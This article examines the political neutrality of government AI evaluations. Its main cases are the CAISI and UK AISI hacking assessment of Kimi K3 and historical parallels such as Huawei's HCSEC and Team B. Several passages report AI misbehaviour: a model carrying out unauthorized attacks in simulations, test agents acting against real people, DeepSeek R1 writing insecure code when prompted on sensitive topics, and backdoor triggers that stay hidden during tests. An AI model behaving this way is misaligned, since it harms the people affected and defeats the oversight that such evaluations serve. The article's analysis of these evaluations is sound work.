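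Political interference would also be harder to discover in China. Much of what the public knows about pressure on CAISI comes from leaks to newspapers, letters from members of Congress and a nonprofit's lawsuit. China has no opposition party that could demand to know why a state institute withheld a result, and its newspapers have far less freedom to publish leaks. A lack of reported interference at CAICT is therefore very weak evidence of its independence.

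### Has Beijing published a test of an American model?

No Chinese ministry or regulator appears to have published an evaluation of a named American model comparable to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek. But state-supported research institutes do score American models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, has ranked OpenAI's models alongside Chinese ones on its FlagEval platform. Such rankings are closer to ordinary research than to an official warning about a foreign product.

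China has less practical need for official reports on American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so few people there depend on a regulator to tell them whether GPT-5.5 is safe. The industry ministry's benchmark is supposed to help companies comply with Chinese rules, which suggests that it, too, is meant for models sold in China.

Access is only part of the explanation. Anyone in China can download OpenAI's gpt-oss or Amazon's Ergo, and a state institute could test them without permission, just as CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models. Beijing may have decided this isn't worth the effort, or it may have tested them without publishing the results. The Foreign Ministry describes its approach as multilateral. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo Jiakun says the United Nations should be the main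 channel for governing AI. He also mentions version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 14 September, which classifies risks and recommends countermeasures but isn't a test of any model.

Beijing's restraint protects it from accusations of publishing slanted comparisons but doesn't make Chinese testing more neutral than CAISI's. CAISI at least names the models it tests and publishes its settings, so outsiders can find its mistakes.

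### Chinese scholars who want common tests

Cai agrees with her government on much of this, including that American chip controls have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. But she says Chinese models still trail the best American ones, and she doubts the popular idea that American pressure will automatically make China stronger. She thinks the pressure could also entrench the gap by leading to duplicated effort and poor substitutes.

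Another Chinese scholar, Xiao Qian, also acknowledges that the United States leads in producing frontier language models, but notes that the gap on benchmarks has narrowed. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao observes that talk of AI safety is increasingly merged with talk of national security. This criticism is milder than the Commerce Ministry's charge of "hegemony", and it describes CAISI's change of name and mandate fairly well.

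Cai goes further than the officials by proposing that the two countries look for common evaluation methods. They could agree on how to test whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or departs from its user's goals when it works as an agent. Neither side would have to reveal commercial secrets or core technology. Her list covers only dangers that both governments say they want to prevent. It leaves out political speech, where they could hardly agree on what a good answer is.

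## Does testing with an ally make the results more credible?

Testing with an ally makes the results somewhat more credible. CAISI and UK AISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and the British institute's involvement makes it very unlikely that American officials invented or altered the scores. It is weaker evidence that the comparison was well chosen, because both governments wanted to know about hacking and the two institutes work closely together. Although both are named on the report, each test may have been run by only one of them.

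### Two hacking tests in a week

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and the assessment came out on 23 July, four days before the company published the weights. CAISI and UK AISI reported two tests, according to the joint text on NIST's website.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Models get partial credit for progress towards a working attack, and the most serious outcome is full control of the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and K3 had ten attempts at it.

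| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs in ten attempts | 1 | none reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, but was far behind the American models. The difference in full exploits is much too large to be chance. K3 solved none of the 41 tasks, and it would very probably have solved at least one if its true success rate were 9% or higher. Its one complete run in ten attempts is harder to interpret, because that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

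K3 probably did less than half of the work in a typical attempt, although The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described its average of 17 steps as getting halfway. The steps are not equal units of work, as TechInformed points out, and the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

CAISI and UK AISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They added that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route for the attacker. The result doesn't show how K3 would do against a well-defended company.

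They also reported that K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. The assessment has no comparable figure for the American models because the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards.

### Few tests and unnamed rivals

The two institutes called their results preliminary and said they had used a small set of benchmarks because of the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. They probably used the model through someone else's service, since the weights were not yet public. If Moonshot ran that service, the institutes may have hesitated to send many private test questions through a Chinese developer's servers.

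CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models over time has a related weakness. It places each model on the ability scale that CAISI also used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3's position is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' positions are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. K3's margin of error is therefore wider, as the institutes acknowledge.

A bigger problem is that the joint text doesn't name the "most cyber-capable" American models, as Shen noticed when the assessment came out. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, published six days earlier, the highest ExploitBench score was 57.2%, so the institutes must have used stronger models or different settings to reach 76%. GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%, which suggests that the settings changed at least slightly.

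The size of the gap depends heavily on which models K3 is compared with. K3 is 44 percentage points behind the unnamed models but only about eight behind GPT-5.5's score in the GLM-5.2 assessment. The institutes may have had good reason to use the newest and strongest models, because they wanted to know how far K3 was from the frontier. But a company that wants to compare K3 with a particular American product can't do so using an average of unnamed models.

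Better results could have followed once Moonshot published K3's weights. Earlier in July, UK AISI had said it would then test the model on the same basis as other open-weight models, but its blog had listed no results from such a test by late November. NIST updated the joint text on 12 August without saying what had changed.

### Did K3 run out of tokens?

The most serious objection to the method is that each attempt on the simulated network ended after 100 million tokens, so a model that works slowly or writes a lot could run out of tokens before it reached a step it couldn't solve.

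UK AISI's own research supports the objection. Its scientists found that a fixed token limit can understate what agents can do, and wrote that performance on its simulated networks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which UK AISI published in July, says that its setup probably slightly underestimated open-weight models because staff had not tried to maximize their performance. That remark was about GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but K3 faced the same simulated network and limit.

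The limit of 100 million tokens is also tighter than it sounds, because it seems to include text that the agent rereads at every step. UK AISI put the cost of a full run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. Anthropic charges far more than that for new text, so most of the tokens must have been stored text that the agent was rereading, which is cheaper. CAISI barely counted rereading when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method would reduce the 100 million tokens to a few million, which is still more than V4 Pro had for each of its shorter hacking tasks.

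A higher limit would help the American models too, but they had less room to improve, since they already averaged 28.5 steps out of 32. The gap in steps would therefore probably narrow, but it is unlikely to disappear, because the best American models finished the whole attack six or seven times in ten under the same limit. The institutes don't state a token limit for ExploitBench, so outsiders can't judge whether one lowered K3's score.

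### Sacks changes his mind about K3 but not about regulation

The day after K3's release, David Sacks, the investor and White House technology adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. He called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had topped a web programming ranking. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that he used the alarm to argue for hands-off AI regulation.

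By 25 July Sacks was saying the panic over Kimi had to stop. He cited the new assessment as evidence that American models were still ahead, and said the lead was even larger counting unreleased models. He was backing Lutnick, who had also cited the joint assessment, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks concluded from K3's weakness that Trump's light regulation was working, though about a week earlier he had drawn the same policy conclusion from its strength.

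Both of his factual claims could be true, since a model can be excellent at building web pages and poor at hacking. But CAISI and UK AISI tested only hacking, so their results can't show who leads in AI overall or whether regulation is a good idea. Chris McGuire, a think-tank researcher, also used the assessment broadly. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he contrasted it with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. The assessment does contradict that claim with respect to hacking.

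The Decoder suggested that the results support the accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would learn a lot about programming and little about attacks. That would explain K3's uneven abilities, but so would a decision by Moonshot to put less effort into K3's hacking skills. Neither institute tested where K3's abilities came from.

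The institutes' own descriptions are more restrained and agree with each other. The joint text says K3 performs "significantly below" the newest leading models, and UK AISI's one-sentence summary says it trails them on "cyber capability". Neither mentions American dominance. A British partner has some influence over a joint text, but none over what American officials write about it on X.

### What UK AISI adds

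A second institute can catch mistakes, such as a badly installed model or a misread result, if both teams run or check the same test. It isn't clear that this happened with K3. The joint text attributes every result to "UK AISI / CAISI", but each office may have run its own test. The Last Ones is UK AISI's simulated network, while CAISI had just used ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and is credited for the charts. When the two governments reported on OpenAI's o1, US AISI (2024) set out its hacking methods and results in separate sections, so readers could tell which office had done what.

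The two institutes' separate work is better evidence that their results are sound. UK AISI's July study compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks. CAISI's earlier assessment, which also covered subjects such as mathematics, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an American model roughly six months older.

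CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months across all the subjects it tested. UK AISI found a lag of five months on the short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that had not been at the frontier. UK AISI's headline range of "4 to 7 months" was therefore slightly favorable to DeepSeek. UK AISI also emphasized that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. An American official who wanted to show that American AI dominates would be unlikely to emphasize that.

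UK AISI also confirmed CAISI's finding that V4 Pro is cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. CAISI found a different saving because it compared V4 Pro with an American model much cheaper than Opus 4.5, but both offices published a result that favors DeepSeek.

A partner can also restrain the wording. The joint text on K3 includes no statement from Lutnick, and it lists K3's lead over GLM-5.2 among its main findings. But CAISI had written about GLM-5.2 in a similarly sober style without British help, so UK AISI may not be the reason for the restraint.

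The partnership does most to counter the suspicion that CAISI made up its results. British staff would have had to go along with the deception and risk their institute's reputation, and the institute has shown little inclination to protect American companies. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents it was testing took action against real people and organizations.

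British interests aren't identical to American ones either. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain should not follow any American ban on Chinese open-weight models, because British startups need cheap models to compete. It also says AISI is valuable because of its technical credibility. If British ministers agree, they have a reason to keep the institute from simply repeating Washington's positions.

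However, the two governments agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. UK AISI's blog lists partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none with a Chinese developer. Like CAISI, UK AISI depends on American companies' goodwill for early access to their models. Two offices that train together and use the same benchmarks are likely to miss the same problems.

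A partner also can't correct a one-sided question if it wants the same answer. Both governments chose to test K3's hacking ability, a reasonable priority for a powerful model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download. Neither published a test of K3's political slant, and Khanna complained about this kind of gap three weeks later.

UK AISI may be most valuable when it publishes alone. American officials reportedly halted CAISI's reviews in June, but they can't order a British institute to stop. A joint report presumably needs both governments' consent, so the US government could block one. Separate British reports give the public access to evidence about American models that CAISI isn't publishing. On 1 December, for example, UK AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers three named OpenAI models on a harder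 simulated network with no planted route for the attacker.

### A network of ten members

CAISI and UK AISI also belong to a wider group of state evaluators. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word CAISI had dropped from its own name six months earlier.

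The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mainly works on methods. In 2025 its members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems. Britain, Singapore and Japan led that exercise (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and issued guidance on automated tests, *Best Practice* (2026).

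Such guidance makes it harder for one member to defend an eccentric method, but it leaves some important questions open. UK AISI reports that members agree evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as bare models, but have not agreed on how to do so. This problem arose in the K3 assessment, which compared American models without their usual safeguards.

Members also bring their national interests to the network. In February 2026, CAISI said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for high-quality measurement. Other members no doubt have their own interests, though few testing bodies state them so openly.

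The former State Department official writing in Just Security wants the network's closest partners to assess Chinese models together regularly, and suggests also involving India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. The official argues that joint testing would make it much harder for Beijing to dismiss any restrictions as American protectionism. More laboratories would certainly catch more errors. But the official wants the tests to provide grounds for restricting Chinese models, and Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would hardly accept a Taiwanese laboratory as impartial.

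A check from outside the US and its allies would be more persuasive, but CAISI and UK AISI cite none for their K3 results. China's CAICT would have no motive to exaggerate K3's weaknesses, but it rarely names the models it tests. Xi Jinping has promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House describes as a counterweight to American influence. If that body ever tests models, Washington will be as suspicious of its results as Beijing is of CAISI's.

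An institute in Brazil or Indonesia could repeat part of the assessment without anyone's permission, because ExploitBench and K3's weights are public. It would need powerful computers, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It could check K3's 32% score, but it couldn't reproduce the 76% score unless CAISI and UK AISI named the American models and their developers provided versions without safeguards.

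## What has protected other state evaluations from political pressure?

State evaluations have resisted political pressure best when the testers fixed their method before they had any results and the sponsor couldn't easily stop publication. The source of funding seems to have mattered less. Huawei funded a British laboratory that found serious faults in Huawei's equipment. The US government paid for a 1976 review of Soviet strength by a panel whose members were chosen for their pessimistic views. CAISI has some of the safeguards that worked elsewhere, but mostly as informal practices that a commerce secretary could end.

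| Case | Who paid | Who chose the people | Who set the method | Who could publish | Did findings displease the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Huawei laboratory | Huawei | British intelligence officials led senior appointments | Britain's cyber security agency, with phone companies | A government-led board | Yes, they exposed bad engineering |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Federal agencies | NIST | NIST, in a public test plan | NIST | Probably, since foreign rivals ranked near the top |
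| Team B, 1976 | The CIA | Officials looking for pessimists | The panel itself | Nobody officially, but it leaked | Not the people who had asked for it |
| US intelligence standards | The government | The director of national intelligence, for senior posts | A written directive | The government | Yes, in 2025 |

### Huawei paid for its own inspection

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010 so that Britain could use the Chinese company's telecoms equipment while checking it for security risks. Huawei owned HCSEC and agreed its budget each year. But the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of the centre's senior managers.

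The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes how a board set up in 2014 supervised HCSEC's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government departments and phone companies. The board sought consensus, but GCHQ could settle disputes. The NCSC's technical director approved the list of products to test after consulting HCSEC and the phone companies, and the NCSC wanted every relevant product tested at least every two years.

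Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year whether HCSEC could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The British government paid for this audit, which covered money, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting. It did not cover the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

HCSEC's findings were bad for Huawei, which paid for the evaluations. HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies. In the software for one mobile base station, it found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library that needs regular updates. A later release had only six copies but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. The board concluded that Huawei's engineering had "serious and systematic defects" and that it could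 give only limited assurance about the long-term risks.

The NCSC also said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering, which many kinds of attacker could exploit. Distinguishing security flaws from state interference in this way would improve CAISI's reports. A high rate of agent hijacking is a flaw whatever its cause, but it isn't evidence that Beijing wanted the model to be weak.

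Each side used the report for its own purposes anyway. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) said the report strengthened American officials' concerns about Huawei, despite the finding about state interference. Huawei claimed the report showed that its equipment had no backdoors, which goes further than the board did. HCSEC could not even confirm that the source code it had examined matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building that software was so disorderly.

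Huawei also pointed out that HCSEC evaluated only Huawei products. This does limit the findings, which are strong evidence about whether Huawei's software was good enough but can't show whether its competitors' software was better. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* called for higher common standards across the industry.

### Protection from Huawei, but not from ministers

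Ernst & Young checked whether HCSEC was independent of Huawei, but not whether it was independent of the British government. The government chose HCSEC's managers, approved its list of tests and chaired its board, so a minister who wanted a harsher report would have faced few formal obstacles. Because CAISI's problem is pressure from its own government, HCSEC's record is a more useful guide than its rules.

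In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027, following new American trade restrictions. The NCSC feared the restrictions would prevent it and HCSEC from checking some products properly. After that decision, a damning report would clearly have been useful to ministers, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's findings evidently did not have to match the policy. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credits Huawei with fixing every vulnerability that HCSEC had reported during 2020 and with "remarkable" progress in replacing outdated components. The board also found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

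Huawei's seat on the board may have helped. All the members, including Huawei's, approved the 2019 and 2021 reports, and their agreement would have been hard to get if the government had exaggerated the faults. But Huawei could not veto unwelcome findings. In 2016 it rejected an HCSEC report on its disorderly software management, and the board later concluded that the problems were real and existed across its product lines.

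The arrangement also had weak points. In 2020 Huawei filled six of nine hardware requests late, and the letter giving HCSEC's managing director authority over money and staff lapsed on 20 December. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to test. The board reported this problem publicly and said the choice must not be "constrained legally or practically". No outside body does a comparable annual check of whether officials have limited CAISI's choices.

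### Chinese winners in an American test

NIST has tested face recognition software for decades. In the ongoing program it began in 2017, any developer in the world could submit an algorithm. NIST published the test plan and technical format in advance, then ran each algorithm on NIST's computers with photographs the developers had not seen, many of them from visa applications, border crossings and police files, so developers couldn't choose flattering examples and NIST didn't have to trust their figures.

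The rankings repeatedly put Chinese and Russian companies near the top. In 2017 NIST also ran a face recognition contest for IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, and Yitu of China and NtechLab of Russia won the prizes. Two years later the Commerce Department restricted American exports to Yitu and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, yet SenseTime still appeared among the leaders in later rankings. The department could restrict the company for its conduct while NIST continued to report how well its software performed.

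NIST also published results that were awkward for the agencies supplying its photographs, because those agencies use face recognition themselves. In December 2019 it reported that many of the 189 algorithms it tested, from 99 developers, falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show this gap between Asian and white faces, so the comparison didn't favor American products.

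Face recognition is easier to test neutrally than a language model. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas somebody has to decide whether an answer about Taiwan is misleading. The face recognition tests were also voluntary, and Amazon did not submit its service, which was controversial at the time. But much of CAISI's work could be done the same way, particularly its tests of hacking, software and mathematics, where a program can check most of the answers.

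NIST has started to move in that direction. In July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A good test of NIST's neutrality would be whether it lets DeepSeek and Moonshot take part on the same terms as OpenAI and publishes the ranking whoever wins.

### Team B and the choice of experts

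In the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA believed it was underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some grounds, because American estimates in the 1960s had understated how many missiles the Soviets would build. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment in which outside panels would see the agency's secret evidence and write competing assessments. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, which assessed Soviet strategic aims and is usually called Team B.

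According to the panel's own report, officials had deliberately chosen members known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel then accused the agencies of paying too much attention to weapons they could count and too little to Soviet intentions, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. This was a reasonable criticism of method, but intentions are harder to check than missiles, so the panel's own beliefs could influence its conclusions more.

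In the clearest example, the panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to detect American submarines other than by sound, but suggested that it might have done so without the Americans noticing. By that reasoning, the panel could infer a threat whether or not it found evidence.

Later evidence contradicted several of Team B's forecasts. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed to about 2% a year since 1976. A 1989 CIA review found that even the agency's regular estimates, which Team B had thought too mild, had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces.

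Outside experts don't protect an evaluation from political control if officials choose them for their opinions. A panel asked to check CAISI's work on China would add little if it were made up of people who want Chinese models banned, or of people who sell services built on them. Team B's alarming conclusions also reached newspapers in December 1976, but nobody outside government could examine the reasoning until its report became public in 1992.

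### What written standards can't prevent

After the failures of intelligence on Iraq's weapons, Congress ordered American spy agencies to adopt common standards for analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets out those standards. It requires analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations, and it forbids them to shape an assessment to suit a policy. Analysts must also describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say when a judgment has changed.

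An analyst can cite these rules when a superior wants a different answer, and an investigator can check the analyst's work against them. In January 2021 the intelligence agencies' ombudsman for analysis, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate on the agencies' analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that analysts of Russia and of China had applied different standards to similar behavior. Some China analysts seemed reluctant to call Beijing's actions interference because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies, a bias that favored Beijing. He also criticized officials for their handling of the reporting on Russia. The directive helped him identify the problem, though it had failed to prevent it.

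In 2025, intelligence analysts who followed the rules concluded in a memo that Venezuela's government probably wasn't directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. This undercut Trump's legal argument for deporting alleged members. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked for a rewrite, but the conclusion didn't change. Gabbard then dismissed the two most senior officials of the council that had produced the memo. Her office said she was removing people who had politicized intelligence.

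The directive protected the text of the assessment but not the people who produced it. It also does not cover what a president or cabinet member says about a finding, or require that findings be published. The public saw the Venezuela memo because a press freedom group requested it under freedom of information law.

### Six safeguards for CAISI

CAISI comes closest to the standard of the face recognition tests in setting its methods in advance. If it published a dated list of its benchmarks before each evaluation, outsiders could confirm that it had chosen them beforehand. For private benchmarks, it could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the test files. The code doesn't reveal the questions, but it would no longer match the files if anyone changed them. When CAISI changes its method, as it did when it dropped a set of puzzles between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it could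 report at least one model's results under both the old and new methods.

Testing American models in the same way would do the most to answer the charge of double standards. HCSEC did not compare Huawei with its rivals, which left it open to that charge. CAISI would have to ask American models the same safeguard questions with their filters removed, and publish a full report on an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo. It would also need to test for political slant with questions on subjects sensitive in Washington as well as Beijing.

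A regular publication schedule makes a missing report easy to notice. HCSEC's board reported every year, and it stated in 2019 and 2021 that it had left nothing out for a confidential annex. CAISI could promise to publish a report on every model above a certain level of ability within, say, 60 days of release, and to state in each report whether it had withheld anything for security reasons. If that promise had already been in place, the halt in publication since 2026 would have required someone to break it publicly and explain why.

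Appointments are harder to protect. A fixed term and a short list of grounds for dismissal would have made it harder to remove a CAISI director within days. But the US Supreme Court has been strengthening the president's power to dismiss officials, which may limit what Congress can do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures on dates fixed in advance, under detailed rules against political interference, yet in August 2025 Trump fired its head hours after a weak jobs report.

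Delaying officials' comments could separate them from an evaluation's findings, as it does for economic statistics. A federal directive has long required executive branch officials to wait a short time after the release of major economic figures before commenting on them. If CAISI had published its first DeepSeek report a day before Lutnick spoke, journalists could have read the scores without his claim that American AI dominates, and he would still have been free to make it. HCSEC's board went further and wrote that it had no power to influence which equipment phone companies bought, and that its findings did not anticipate the government's policy review.

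A right of reply would let DeepSeek or Z.ai point out a wrong setting before CAISI published its results, as Anthropic presumably could when it received findings about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. CAISI could print the developer's answer beside those results. A deadline of a week or two would stop a company from using the process to delay a warning. Huawei's mistaken rejection of the 2016 report is a good reason not to let developers veto publication. Chinese developers might decline to answer, but readers would still know that CAISI had asked.

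The commerce secretary could order five of the six changes immediately without a new law, but a successor could cancel them just as quickly. The sixth, protection from dismissal, would require legislation. Congress could make the safeguards harder to abandon than a promise on a website by adding them to the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee advanced in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

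### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants private auditors to do much of the testing. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, oversee them and decide which firm audits which model. AI companies that chose to take part would fund the system through fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare the system with crash tests for cars and the independent testing of aircraft.

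The plan's best feature is that neither the developer nor a commerce secretary would have to choose the auditor. A company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and a government can pick a severe one, as Team B shows. Both would be harder if a neutral office assigned the auditor, perhaps partly at random.

However, Garcia and Siegel Singh designed the clearinghouse to protect audits from industry, and it would protect them less well from the government. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions are eroding the independence and expertise of federal agencies. These include *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to dismiss commissioners. A federal clearinghouse would face the same pressure. Officials who could not change an audit might still withdraw a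 firm's accreditation.

The plan would also work poorly for Chinese models. Moonshot has little reason to pay into an American system, and an opt-in scheme financed by American companies would mostly produce evidence about American models. The clearinghouse could assign auditors to popular open-weight models without their developers' consent. The government would probably have to pay for those audits, but it still wouldn't choose the auditors.

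### Common standards and $60 million a year

The former State Department official writing in Just Security proposes keeping the work at CAISI and raising the center's funding to about $60 million a year, roughly four times its 2026 level. NIST would work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model, covering jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Any model that met the standards, American or foreign, open or closed, would count as safe.

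The standards would start as voluntary guidance, which NIST can't make binding but others can. The official cites NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice and became a condition of defense contracts. Cloud companies and large customers might adopt the AI standards first, followed by federal buyers.

A common pass mark would be much better than reports that only compare Chinese models with a changing set of American ones. If the limit for successful hijacking attacks were 5%, an American model hijacked in 8% of attempts would fail too. The money would also help CAISI test more models and repeat its results.

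Two features make the proposal less neutral than it sounds. The criterion on ideology counts only alignment with a foreign adversary, so a model that repeated the US government's talking points would meet it. American developers would also help write the standards, but the official mentions no role for foreign developers. The official predicts that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing, before anyone has set the thresholds, whereas NIST's face recognition staff did not announce in advance who would do badly. The prediction might be right about most Chinese models, but no public hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

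### What the House report asks of evaluators

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined where the models came from, how developers trained them, how companies obtained them and whether the United States offered good alternatives.

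The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the findings. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US computers, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had authorized 25 families of Chinese models and said that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year. Bot Mutiny reviewed part of the report and found no allegation there that the three companies had broken the law.

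These figures support early testing. A company that learns of a serious fault after building its products around a model has a much harder choice than one that learns of it beforehand. The chairmen make this argument in their foreword by comparing Chinese AI with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that AI is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products.

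The report has 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" naming the models inside a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The standard and the bill of materials could apply to all models and would help any evaluator, but the call for systematic evaluation covers only Chinese models, as Smalley summarizes it.

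One of the chairmen's findings is that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is technically plausible, since a hidden trigger could stay inactive during a test. There is also some evidence of unusual behavior. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the party considers sensitive.

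But CrowdStrike found this with a test. If evaluators treated a clean result as a sign that the danger was well hidden, they would repeat Team B's mistake about submarines, and no Chinese developer could pass. They could instead look for specific hidden behaviors in both Chinese and American models, and report how likely their methods were to find one. Researchers can estimate this likelihood by planting backdoors in models and seeing whether the testers find them.

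The chairmen stated their conclusion when they opened the investigation in April, saying that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions to build on Chinese models threatened critical infrastructure, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Politicians may do that because a congressional investigation is openly political, but an evaluator who works from their recommendations needs more distance from politics. The report also has a classified annex, so the public can't judge all the evidence behind it.

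*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The government would in effect be advertising models as well as testing them. Another proposal in Congress, a draft described by Yuanyue Dang in the South China Morning Post, would have the State Department compare Chinese and American systems within 180 days, using "independent, publicly available benchmarks". The State Department is no more neutral than Commerce, but outsiders could check its figures because the benchmarks would be public.

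### Can a test meant to justify a ban be neutral?

A skeptic could object, with some justification, that evaluations commissioned to justify restrictions can't be neutral, whatever rules the testers follow. A government that wants a ban has a reason to test the products it dislikes, ask about their known weaknesses and stop when it has enough bad results.

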